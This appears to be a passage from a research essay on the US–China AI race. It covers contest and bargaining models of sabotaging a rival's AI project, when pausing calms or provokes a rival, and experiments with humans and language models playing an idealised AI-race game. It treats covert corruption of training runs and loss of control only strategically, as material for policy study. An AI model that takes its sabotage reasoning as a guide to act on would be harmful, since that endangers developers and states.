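A leader that expects attacks can hold back. Gürtler and Münster's players do this when they refuse to take a free step forward. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe later work by Gürtler and Münster in which some contestants go further, and help their rivals or sabotage themselves early on to avoid attention. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model also lets its rival catch up, but the firms there stay careful after they draw level, while contestants who hold back to avoid attack are waiting for a final sprint. An AI developer that held back in this way could use the early quiet for safety work, but it would have no margin left at the end, when its systems were most dangerous.

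The leader can also hide its lead. Chowdhury and Gürtler think the most important remedy may be to keep contestants from learning who is ahead, so they don't know whom to attack. In laboratory experiments, this restored effort in the early rounds. Employers would want that, but in an AI race more early effort may just mean more racing. Hiding a lead is also difficult at present. Barnett and Scher think rivals can probably see a good deal, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, though they expect this could change.

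Defense is the most obvious response to sabotage, but in 2015 Chowdhury and Gürtler wrote that defensive measures and their effects on welfare remained unexplored. They count spending on defense as pure waste because it adds nothing to anyone's output. According to a 2005 figure they cite, American firms spent 8 to 24 percent of their IT budgets on data security. An AI project that has to keep out a foreign state would presumably need to spend more.

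Finally, the leader can try to get out of its rivals' reach, which is the option that does most harm to safety. In Gürtler and Münster's contest, a leader becomes safe from attack at three steps, but it first has to pass through the positions where its rivals attack, so it wants to get through them as fast as possible. An intelligence explosion might let a state do that, if the state didn't pause.

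### Adding an attack to the safety formula

None of these contests includes safety work, but the formula from *Racing to the Precipice* does. There the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. If an attack removes an amount *a* from the lead, the leader's safety becomes

min(1, (Δ − *a*)/*e*).

Suppose *e* = 0.6 and an attack removes 0.2 from the lead. A leader with a lead of 0.3 has 0.1 left, and its safety falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. A leader with a lead of 0.9 has 0.7 left, which is still above the 0.6 needed for full safety, so its safety doesn't change. Any lead of 0.8 or more would keep full safety after this attack.

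These figures assume the attack comes first and the leader then adjusts. An early attack of this size still leaves the rival worse off. Against the smaller lead, it cuts the rival's expected payoff from 0.2 to about 0.07.

Now suppose the rival waits to attack until the leader has committed itself to a safety level of 0.5 and can't change it. The attack takes away 0.2, which leaves the rival 0.1 behind and able to win with a safety level just under 0.4. The rival's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to nearly 0.4, so it accepts an increase in the chance of disaster from 50 to 60 percent. A late attack can therefore benefit the rival even when an early attack of the same size wouldn't.

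The leader would have to choose a safety level of 0.17 from the start to rule out a late attack. It would then lose as much safety as it would have lost to an early attack, even if no attack ever came. The leader with a lead of 0.9 doesn't have this problem, because its rival could win after a late attack only with a safety level below 0.3, and would do better by staying behind, which is worth 0.4.

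Defense can recover part of the loss. Suppose that using 0.05 of the lead for defense would halve the damage from an attack. The leader with 0.3 could then count on keeping 0.15, which allows a safety level of 0.25 instead of 0.17. If an attack were unlikely, the same defense would instead lower the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.42.

### Chosen and imposed delay

The formula includes only the lead that remains after an attack. It leaves out the time the attack takes, which may be useful.

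Suppose a state is 12 months ahead and has to stay ahead even after an attack that sets it back 8 months. It can choose to pause for at most 4 months. If it pauses for those 4 months and is then attacked, the frontier of AI stands still for 12 months, with 4 months of *chosen delay* followed by 8 months of *imposed delay*. The frontier would have stood still for just as long if nobody had attacked and the leader had paused until its rival caught up, but the leader would have chosen all 12 months of delay.

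If the attack never comes, the leader returns to full speed after 4 months, with 8 months of lead that it doesn't dare use. The threat alone therefore gives the world less time than an undisturbed leader could have, and only an actual attack makes up the lost time.

A month of imposed delay is usually worth less than a month of chosen delay. A leader that chooses to pause knows when the pause will start, keeps its staff and machines, and can plan long experiments. If the pause is imposed, the leader may have lost machines it needed, and some of its best people will be making repairs. If a share *q* of normal safety work continues during the outage, the leader gets 4 + 8*q* months of safety work, which is 8 months if half the work continues and 4 if none does.

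Whether this is an improvement depends on what the leader would have done otherwise. If it would have paused for 6 months, it gets more safety work done with the attack as long as *q* is above one quarter. If it would have paused for the full 12, the attack can't help. If it would have raced without pausing, almost any safety work during the outage is a gain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is about this last kind of leader. It argues that attacks, or the threat of them, can stop an advanced developer from rushing ahead, and that even operations less ambitious than stealing a model's weights could erase a substantial part of a developer's lead. Chowdhury and Gürtler similarly argue that sabotage can leave society better off when the effort it discourages was wasteful, as with lobbying or bribery.

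An outage helps safety most if it stops the training of new models but leaves the old ones available to study. An attack on a training cluster's power supply might do that if copies of the existing models are running elsewhere. Covertly corrupting a model could be much worse for safety, because the leader would have to find out which of its experiments it could still trust and use some of the lost months to repeat old work.

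Delay imposed by sabotage doesn't help if the leader rushes to avoid it. Suppose the leader needs 10 months of full-speed work to get out of its rival's reach, and expects the rival to be ready to strike in month 12. A 6-month pause would postpone the leader's escape to month 16 and expose it to attack for 4 months. It therefore skips the pause and gets out of reach in month 10, so neither a pause nor an attack delays its work. Tan likewise finds that verification slows the race during development but makes its end less stable.

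The attack may also come too late to delay the frontier. If the leader has paused for all 12 months, its rival has just caught up. An attack then stops only the leader. The rival advances the frontier immediately and is 8 months ahead by the time the leader recovers. The safety research from the pause still exists, but the rival may not have done any of its own and may not use the leader's. This is the late attack in the formula, expressed in months, and a rival that mainly wants to win would prefer it.

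### Where AI differs from a contest

Chowdhury and Gürtler observe that in every contest model with sabotage, the total probability of winning is fixed, so what one contestant loses the others gain. They doubt this assumption even for patent races. In AI, both states could end up with safe and useful systems, or neither could, and the size of the prize could also change. Economists recommend narrowing the gap between winning and losing to reduce sabotage. Their main worry is that people then work less hard, but that side effect would be welcome in AI. A credible promise to share the benefits would give the rival less reason to attack and both sides less reason to hurry. Tan proposes sharing the prize near the end of the race for this purpose.

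*Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, however, finds that when several contestants can win a prize, sabotage shifts toward the weaker ones. Between two states, a second prize only makes losing less bad, but among three or more it could shift attacks onto whichever state was in danger of getting nothing.

*Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (2025) models groups in which some members would be worse off if their group won, and can work to make it lose. An employee of a leading AI project who thought it was heading for disaster would be in this position. In standard contest models, by contrast, saboteurs always come from a rival.

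The models also leave out the risk of a disaster that harms everyone. That risk can restrain the rival, which is why the early attack in the formula isn't worthwhile, but it can also provoke an attack that no contest model would predict. In Gürtler and Münster's model, rivals leave a distant leader alone because they can no longer win. A state that expects the leader's superintelligence to escape control, or to be used against it, would have a reason to attack even with no hope of winning, so a three-step lead might not protect the leader from attack.

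Most of these contests also end before anyone can retaliate. *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments* (Vandegrift and Yavas, 2010) found that people who kept meeting the same opponent chose sabotage less often than people whose opponents changed. Chowdhury and Gürtler add that retaliation deters sabotage only if the victim can identify the attacker, and that it can escalate if each reprisal provokes another. The United States and China will still face each other after any attack. Covert interference is safer for the attacker than a missile strike mainly because the victim may not know whom to blame.

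## Whether a rival state would strike, and whether slowing down would calm it

A state that attacks another's AI project risks a war, so theories of why wars start may predict its choice better than contest models based on promotions or sport. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some deal that both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives two main reasons why states may still fail to reach one. Each side may know things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and may have reasons to mislead the other about them. Or the two sides may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement.

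A *preventive attack* is one that a state makes now because it expects the balance of power to shift against it. The main cause is the commitment problem, which is that a state that is getting stronger can't guarantee that it won't use its new strength.

### A promise the leader can't make

Suppose a leading state and its rival have 100 units of wealth and influence to divide, and the rival now has 45. If the rival attacks the leader's AI project, it can secure those 45 but loses 10 in the fighting, which leaves 35. If it waits until the leader makes a breakthrough, it expects to have 20. It therefore attacks unless the leader can credibly promise it at least 35.

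The leader would be willing to make that promise. If it would also lose 10 by fighting, war would leave it with 45, whereas giving the rival 35 would leave it with 65. The difference of 20 is what the war would have destroyed. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that this holds generally in a simple bargaining game. If both sides know each other's strength and it isn't about to change, buying off a dissatisfied opponent is always better than fighting, however much it takes. But in the example, the leader's strength is about to change. The rival can work out in advance that after the breakthrough, 20 will be enough to keep the peace and nothing will force the leader to hand over the other 15.

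According to Powell, large, rapid shifts in power explain three kinds of war: preventive wars, wars that start because striking first is an advantage, and wars over things that affect future strength, such as strategic territory. AI might produce an unusually large shift. The LessWrong forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that other countries can normally punish a state for breaking a treaty, but couldn't punish one that superintelligence had made dominant. Its author thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would have a more than 50 percent chance of becoming that dominant. That is a guess, and the rival's decision depends on whether its own government believes something similar. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the premises behind a Chinese decision to attack, and the first is that China expects to be almost totally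 disempowered if the United States gets superintelligence alone.

### When a pause removes the motive

A pause can remove the rival's reason to attack by letting it catch up. Suppose the leader is twelve months ahead, and the rival would get 20 if the leader made the breakthrough with that full lead, 45 if they arrived together, and proportionate amounts in between. After a six-month pause, the rival could expect 32.5, which is still less than the 35 it gets by attacking. After a pause of 7.2 months, it could expect 35 and would have no reason to attack. A leader that paused for eight months would then be safer than one that paused for six, and would get more safety work done. But its lead would shrink to four months, and if the rival also slowed down because it had less to copy, the pause would have to be longer.

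A slower leader also has more time to compensate its rival. Suppose the leader can give the rival up to 10 units a year in trade, chips or access to its AI, and can't take them back. As the leader's AI improves, what the rival could get by fighting falls steadily from 35 units to 20. If this takes six months, the leader can give only 5 units toward a loss of 15, so the rival attacks at the start. If it takes eighteen months, the transfers cover the whole loss and the rival never does better by attacking. The leader also has a reason to continue the transfers, because the rival could still attack if they stopped.

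This is how slowing down can split a large shift of power into steps that are each too small to fight over. The steps don't help without the payments, since a rival that looks ahead will add the steps up. Pausing for a year and then making the whole breakthrough in a month doesn't help either, because the rival can accept a year of payments and attack just before the breakthrough, when it is again comparing 35 with 20. To calm its rival, the leader has to go slowly while power is shifting. Aschenbrenner's six-month delay in the middle of an intelligence explosion would at least divide the shift in two, though either half might still be large enough to fight over.

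Powell describes another cause of war that doesn't depend on a sudden shift. A state may find it more expensive to arm itself against a threat forever than to try to eliminate it. A rival that has to spend enormous sums every year to stay within reach of the leader could come to see an attack as cheaper. A pause would reduce this risk, because the rival could spend less and still keep up.

### When a pause adds to the danger

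A pause also lengthens the period in which the leader could be attacked. Suppose the leader still needs twelve months of full-speed work and faces a 3 percent chance of attack in each month, or about 31 percent in all. If it pauses for six months before doing that work, and the monthly chance falls to 1 percent during the pause but returns to 3 percent afterward, the total rises to about 35 percent. If the monthly chance after the pause is instead 2 percent, the total falls to about 26 percent. A pause therefore makes an attack less likely overall only if it reduces the later risk by more than the risk it adds.

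The leader can also resume at will, so a pause has the same weakness as the promise of 35. A rival can safely wait only if it would notice the restart and be able to attack before the breakthrough. A rival that needs one month to notice and two to prepare can leave the leader alone for now if the leader would need six months of work after restarting. If the leader would need only two months, the rival has to attack during the pause or give up the chance.

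The leader may shorten that time without breaking any promise. It may keep buying chips during the pause, and its safety researchers may learn things that also make models more capable. Chips that serve customers can probably go back to training fairly quickly. A late pause is therefore more alarming to a rival than an early one, though it may also be better for safety research. Amodei argues for slowing down now rather than in 2023 on the grounds that stronger models teach safety researchers more.

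Defensive work can have a similar effect. If the leader spends its pause moving data centers underground, the rival knows that an attack will be harder in a year and may decide to attack sooner.

A pause is most likely to calm a rival that can see the leader has paused, gains ground during the pause, and would still have time to act if the leader resumed. If the leader keeps its advantage and could resume suddenly and finish quickly, a pause mainly gives the rival more time to attack.

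### Whether hiding the lead protects the leader

In 2014 the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro published *Known Unknowns*, a model of what happens when one state can't be sure whether another is building up its power. They distinguish shifts in power that come from economic growth from shifts that a state chooses to cause by investing in weapons. If the opponent can see the investment perfectly, peace holds, because the state expects that investing would provoke an attack and so doesn't invest. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the same effect in MAIM, their proposal for deterrence by sabotage. If the investment can stay hidden, the state is tempted to finish it in secret and then reveal the result. Its opponent knows this and may attack without proof. Debs and Monteiro use the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as their example.

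The same reasoning applies to a leader that says it has paused. It can keep its word or secretly push for the breakthrough, which lowers its payoff by 5 whatever happens. If it keeps its word and nobody attacks, the leader gets 55 and the rival 45. Before the deduction for pushing, a successful secret push gives the leader 80 and the rival 20, and an attack leaves the leader with 45 and the rival with 35. The rival has some chance of noticing a secret push in time and attacks whenever it does. The table shows how often the leader would cheat and the rival would attack if neither could do better by changing its own behavior.

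| Chance of noticing a secret push | Leader pushes in secret | Rival attacks after seeing nothing | Chance of an attack overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 72% | 75% |
| 50% | 57% | 33% | 52% |
| 60% | Never | Never | None |

In the first row, the rival attacks a leader that had paused in about 39 percent of all cases. It attacks because it would probably miss a secret push, so seeing no sign of one is little reassurance. In the second row, seeing nothing is more reassuring, so the rival attacks less often without evidence, and the leader takes advantage by cheating more. Once the rival's chance of noticing a secret push passes about 57 percent, the leader no longer gains by cheating, so it stops cheating and the rival stops attacking. The exact figures depend on the payoffs, but they show how an honest pause can fail to protect a leader whose rival can't check it.

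In this example, a rival that has seen nothing attacks only if it thinks the chance of a secret push is above 40 percent. A leader could protect itself by hiding its work completely, as long as nobody suspected it of a secret push. American companies can hardly do that when they announce their progress every few weeks. Once the rival is suspicious, secrecy mostly hides the evidence that would have reassured it. Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective an attack would be, the more likely it is to hit a state that wasn't building up its power.

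The LessWrong post explains why a rival would struggle to verify a pause. Satellites can show how large a data center is, but not which algorithms run on it, and a developer's progress will become harder to judge as more of its best models stay inside the company. Well-placed spies could supply much of the missing information. If so, a leader that removes every foreign spy from its laboratories may also remove its rival's best evidence that it has paused.

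More information doesn't always prevent war, though. Powell's example is Britain in the late 1930s, which became more willing to fight as it became surer of Hitler's aims. Openness helps a leader if its rival finds the leader's real intentions acceptable, but a rival with firm evidence that the leader planned to dominate it would, like Britain, have more reason to attack.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows what anyone else can do. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the problem, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. A pause would lengthen the period that worries Kreps. But if Debs and Monteiro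 are right, rivals' poor view of each other's progress is more dangerous than the length of the period, and inspectors in the data centers would do more for stability than a faster race.

Uncertainty may sometimes restrain a rival too. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that national leaders may avoid a great risk when they don't know how large or near the danger is, although the same uncertainty could make the pressure to act especially strong.

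### When both states can sabotage

In the examples so far, only the rival decides whether to attack. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Root (2026), models both the United States and China as making that choice. It starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

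To see why, suppose each state gets a payoff of 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 5 and its victim gets 1. A state that sabotages gets 5 instead of 4 if its rival cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival sabotages, so both sabotage and get 2 each.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition usually makes cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs above, a player who sabotages a cooperator gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in every later round if the victim responds with sabotage forever after. Cooperation can therefore last if the chance of another round is at least one third.

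Wonder weapons may help explain the problem. If a state that sabotaged alone could get 9 instead of 5, its immediate gain over cooperating would be 5, and cooperation would need at least a 71 percent chance of another round. A weapon that decides the whole rivalry also makes another round less likely, which makes cooperation even harder to sustain.

In Root's last extension, AGI development also creates dangers that build up over time and threaten both states, such as misuse, loss of control, and the spread of the technology to others. These dangers could make it worthwhile to cooperate on nonproliferation. To continue the example, suppose each act of sabotage adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would lower each state's payoff by 30. The added risk lowers the saboteur's expected payoff by 1.5, more than the 1 it gains from the act, so cooperation becomes the better choice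 whatever the other state does.

As in Tan's model, this works only if a state's own choice changes the danger. Sabotage might increase the danger by making the victim rush, or by spreading stolen and damaged models. But it might also reduce the danger by stopping a reckless project, and then shared risk would be a reason to attack.

Root's basic game is more informative about two evenly matched states than about a leader and a rival. A pause can't avert sabotage in a single round, but it can help when the game repeats and each side responds to the other's last move.

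### How likely an attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025) give a more detailed assessment in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They use research on power shifts and war to identify what would push a state toward preventive attack, and apply it to three scenarios. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. The newsletter Import AI quotes their framework's four variables from a later version of the study.

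The first variable is the expected shift in the balance of power. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if national leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last. A pause could slow the change, but it wouldn't persuade anyone that AGI was unimportant. It might even make AGI seem more important, since a government that gives up months of its lead must take the technology very seriously. Import AI describes a similar problem. Policymakers need to understand how powerful AI may become, but those who do may be more willing to attack.

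The second variable is how well the rival's available methods of attack would work. In the bargaining example, the attack was certain to prevent the breakthrough. If it might fail, and a failed attack leaves the rival with 20 minus the 10 it spent on the attack, then attacking makes sense only if the chance of success is above 40 percent. A cyberattack that delays the breakthrough by a few months wouldn't count as a success unless the rival could use those months to catch up.

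The third is how much the attacker would lose by using those methods, which depends heavily on the type of attack. If the rival's loss from covert interference is only 2, because the leader probably won't trace it, a chance of success above 8 percent is enough to justify trying. A state that would never risk a missile strike might still try to corrupt a training run. Burdette and Demelash give a low probability of war, which shouldn't reassure a leader much about covert sabotage.

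The fourth is whether the rival thinks conflict with the leader is inevitable, for instance because it expects the leader to use its strength to make excessive demands. A rival that expects conflict would rather fight while it is still strong. A pause could make conflict seem less inevitable if it showed that the leader cared about safety as well as winning. It is less likely to help if the leader also announces that it wants to stay far ahead for good.

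Burdette and Demelash also conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, and they keep that conclusion in the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. So the leader may be more dangerous to its rival than the rival is to the leader. In the bargaining example, a leader with a monopoly has 80 and would fall to 55 if the rival got AGI too. A successful attack would use up 10 and leave the leader with 70, which is 15 more than if the rival got AGI. The rival's possible gain from attacking before the breakthrough was also 15, but a state that already has AGI knows more about what it is protecting and may have much better weapons.

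If a leader gets to AGI first and then pauses for safety work, its government may be tempted to sabotage a rival that is closing in. That could give the leader more time for safety work, as long as the rival didn't retaliate. But a rival that expects to be sabotaged has another reason to attack before the leader gets to AGI. Gürtler and Münster's contest had the same difficulty, since the player one step ahead was safe mainly because it was ready to sabotage the player behind. A leader that could convincingly rule out sabotage would remove the rival's extra reason to attack, but it would also give up part of its own protection.

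### Nuclear weapons and other ways of catching up

In an essay on AGI for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI probably won't end nuclear powers' ability to destroy each other. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear opponent, a state would have to find and destroy nearly all of the opponent's weapons at once, or build an almost perfect defense against them. It couldn't test either plan under real conditions, and the opponent could respond by using decoys, moving its weapons at random, cutting its communications off from outside networks, and adding other ways to deliver warheads. A state couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed opponent even if AGI gave it a far superior economy and conventional forces.

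If Fearon is right, the figure of 20 in the bargaining example may be too low for China. A country that nobody can safely invade keeps its independence after the leader's breakthrough, and if it values that at 35 or more, it has no reason to attack. It could still lose a great deal of trade and influence, but those losses would come more slowly than a military defeat and would leave it time to respond.

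However, the argument protects the leader only if the rival accepts it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI. Brundage warns that a state that thinks its deterrent will soon be useless may feel it has to strike first. Rendall and colleagues likewise think even an unjustified fear of a disarming attack could make a state quick to fire in a crisis. Neither government can run an experiment to settle who is right, and a cautious military planner may well prepare for the worst.

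Mueller groups the ways of averting an attack into three kinds. A state can protect its AI facilities so that an attack looks likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive through openness and shared technology. Threats of retaliation work poorly against attacks that the attacker can deny, so nuclear weapons should deter the most destructive attacks on a leader more than covert ones. A pause would belong to the third approach and would appeal more to a rival if it came with some of the shared benefits.

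A rival may also be able to recover without attacking. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the Washington research institute CNAS doubts that whichever of the United States and China reached AGI first would automatically dominate the other. The leader would still have to turn AGI into wealth, weapons or influence, at a cost that made this better than the alternatives, and it might sometimes fail. The longer this took, the more time the other state would have to catch up after the breakthrough, and the less it would gain by attacking beforehand.

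CNAS advises the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. Both plans are for a US that has fallen behind, and China would presumably consider the same options if it were behind. It may also be hard to tell whether a country is approaching AGI or already has it, since AGI might arrive gradually or without outsiders noticing. A rival that waits to act until the leader is close could therefore act on a false alarm or discover that it is too late.

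The rival has less reason to attack if it might be able to steal the technology after the leader's breakthrough. Suppose a successful theft would raise its payoff from 20 to 45. If it has at least a 60 percent chance of succeeding, it can expect 35 or more by waiting and doesn't need to attack. If better security cuts that chance to 20 percent, it can expect only 25, and attacking is the better option again. So if the leader used a pause to secure its models, as Parrack suggests, sabotage would become more likely unless the leader also offered the rival a reliable share of the benefits.

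## Experiments, sports records and war games

Most predictions about leads and attacks assume that leaders and rivals work out their best move and make it. Researchers have watched online volunteers, students, athletes and people playing government officials make choices that resemble parts of this problem, but nobody has been able to watch two states decide whether to attack each other's AI projects.

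### Two players in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) report the experiment closest to an AI race. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe and Unsafe development. A player moved forward one step by choosing Safe or one and a half by choosing Unsafe. Choosing Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points in that round, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

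Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared it. Only the winner then risked a setback, which would take away all their points. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

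In a nine-round race, these rules give a player the following average earnings in points:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Always Unsafe against Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

At the two higher risk levels, a pair of careful players does far better than a pair of reckless ones. But a player who expects a reckless opponent earns a little more by being reckless too, even at 90 percent risk. A player facing a careful opponent is also tempted to make one Unsafe move, which wins the race by half a step. At the highest risk level, that move brings only a 10 percent chance of a setback, so it is worth about 99 points.

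Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected less Unsafe play when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's appetite for gambling, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 90 or 60 percent.

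The researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent after seeing how people behaved, and this group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. One figure caption in the paper reverses the difference between this group and the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent, but the summary statistics are clear. The difference might not be due to the risk level. About 69 percent of the lower-risk group were South African, compared with 23 percent of the higher-risk group, and the difference in choices isn't statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics.

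Those regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. They are exploratory, meaning the researchers chose them after the planned tests had failed. The clearest pattern is that people responded to their opponent's last move. For a player who had just played Safe in a level race, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. That would raise a 50 percent chance of switching to about 65 percent.

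The evidence about leads is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a player who was further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe. In the full regression that includes each player's first move, the coefficient is −0.296 per step (p = 0.048), so a one-step lead would lower a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe to about 43 percent. When the regression leaves out the first move, the coefficient is −0.238 (p = 0.113), which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

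The effect also depends on the player's last move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect reverses, and each extra step of lead is associated with about a fifth higher odds of playing Unsafe. Simpler regressions that average over all these situations also find slightly more Unsafe play among players who were further ahead, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Leaders in a calm race were probably a little more careful, but the experiment doesn't show that leaders in general were.

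Two features of the design make it harder to apply the result to states. All players started level, so a player could get ahead only by playing Unsafe more often than the opponent, whereas a state that leads because it has more chips hasn't necessarily been reckless. Losers also faced no risk, so a player who had given up hope of winning could play Unsafe just to collect the extra 1.4 points a round. That alone could make people who fell behind look more reckless. In an AI race, a rival far behind could still suffer from a disaster, including one it had caused itself.

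Players had no way to set each other back, so the experiment doesn't show how a leader behaves when it expects an attack. Its best-supported result fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader slows down only if it expects its rival to do the same. It also suggests that restraint may be fragile, because players tended to answer one Unsafe move with another.

### Language models in the same race

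In August 2026, a group that included both of those researchers published *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which had seven language models play the same game and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33 percent, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 percent, compared with 56 percent for humans. People also varied much more among themselves. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven typical patterns of play, humans appeared in all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 race fell into one of two.

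The models also differed in how they responded to leads. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as having a strong taste for risk, the order reversed, to 63 percent in the lead and 50 percent in last place. People's taste for gambling had made no clear difference in the earlier experiment. The model may have been following the character description more than responding to its position.

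The models may not have understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the choices sometimes depended on which letter stood for which action, although the game was the same.

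Theory predicted neither the people's play nor the models' well. In an evolutionary version of the race, where players tend to copy strategies that earn more, Unsafe play should be almost universal at maximum risks of 10 and 60 percent and fall to about 2 percent at 90. The people played Unsafe 56 to 64 percent of the time at all three risk levels. A government planning a pause could reasonably expect its rival to respond less sharply to risk than a theory of perfectly calculating players predicts, but these results can't show how much less.

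### Laboratory tournaments with sabotage

Economists have run many experiments in which people compete for a prize and can damage each other's work. The participants are mostly students, and sabotage usually means paying a small amount to reduce another participant's score.

Christine Harbring and Bernd Irlenbusch's *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2011) tested the prediction that a bigger prize causes more sabotage. Some participants played employers and set the wages for winners and losers, while others chose how hard to work and how much to sabotage. Both work and sabotage rose as the gap between the winner's and loser's wages widened.

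In the same experiment, workers sabotaged less when their employer paid generously overall, even though they were still competing. They also sabotaged less when employers and workers could talk and agree on more equal prizes. These results favor sharing the benefits of AI, but a rival state, unlike the workers in the laboratory, couldn't be sure of receiving what it was promised.

Participants used the destructive option less when it was called "sabotage". Students may be reluctant to do something that sounds dishonest, but the word is unlikely to deter an intelligence service. If shame explains much of the restraint in these experiments, the experiments probably understate states' willingness to use sabotage.

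An earlier experiment by Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues, *Sabotage in Corporate Contests* (2007), put stronger and weaker contestants together. Sabotage varied with the mix of contestants. Sabotage fell when victims could learn who had attacked them, but some victims then retaliated.

Some people will pay to sabotage others even when they gain no money by it. In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (2014), Gary Charness, David Masclet and Marie Claire Villeval paid participants a fixed wage for a task and told them how they ranked. Knowing their rank made people work harder, but some also spent their own money to damage others' work and move up. Allowing sabotage reduced performance considerably. Giving participants a shared group identity discouraged sabotage among peers but increased rivalry inside the group.

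States care about status too, and many politicians describe AI as a contest that their country must win. A promise to share the economic gains might not satisfy a government that mainly minds coming second. The experiment shows that this motive exists, but the sums involved were small, so we can't infer from it whether a government would risk war over its rank.

In *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage* (2013), Oliver Gürtler, Johannes Münster and Petra Nieken studied whether hiding the standings protects the leader. Participants in their experiment who could see the standings halfway through had reason to hold back early, because the leader attracts the most sabotage. When the experimenters hid the standings, participants worked harder in the first half.

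Part of that benefit comes from leaving saboteurs unsure whom to attack, so it disappears when only two states are competing. An experimenter can also control what all the participants know, but a state that hides its progress can't control what its rival suspects.

### Judo and football

Athletes compete for things they want, and they have usually spent years learning when breaking a rule is worthwhile. Loukas Balafoutas, Florian Lindner and Matthias Sutter made use of this in *Sabotage in Tournaments: Evidence from a Natural Experiment* (2012), which studied the Judo World Championships before and after a rule change that almost removed the penalty for one kind of sabotage. Sabotage in judo means using illegal moves to stop an opponent from fighting properly, instead of trying to throw them.

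Sabotage became more common after a rule change gave fighters less to lose by it, and the better fighters were more often its victims. The study's strength is that this change came from the rules rather than from differences between fighters. A before-and-after comparison can still pick up other changes in the sport, such as different tactics or stricter referees. But the result agrees with the laboratory experiments, and suggests that giving a rival more to lose from an attack would protect a leader even if the rival wanted to win just as much as before.

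Deutscher and colleagues used German Bundesliga football matches to test their theory that the weaker contestant turns to sabotage. They treated fouls as sabotage and found that weaker teams relied on them more.

The result is hard to apply to states. A referee can penalize a foul immediately, and the next match starts at 0–0. Between states, the main punishment comes from the victim, and the damage can last for years. The weaker team is also usually weaker at everything, whereas a state that is behind in AI may have excellent hackers or a large nuclear arsenal. Finally, a leading state that develops AI too fast to be safe can put other states at risk, and a match has no equivalent danger.

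Records from judo and football show that skilled people attack more when attacking has little downside and their other ways of winning are poor. They can't show how much smaller the downside of attacking a data center would have to be before a government tried it.

### War games

War games resemble an AI race between states much more closely. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game for studying when the United States or China might use cyberattacks, military force or other extreme measures against parts of the other's AI industry, either to secure a lead or to stop the other from reaching AGI first. The game is also meant to show how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks players will take, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

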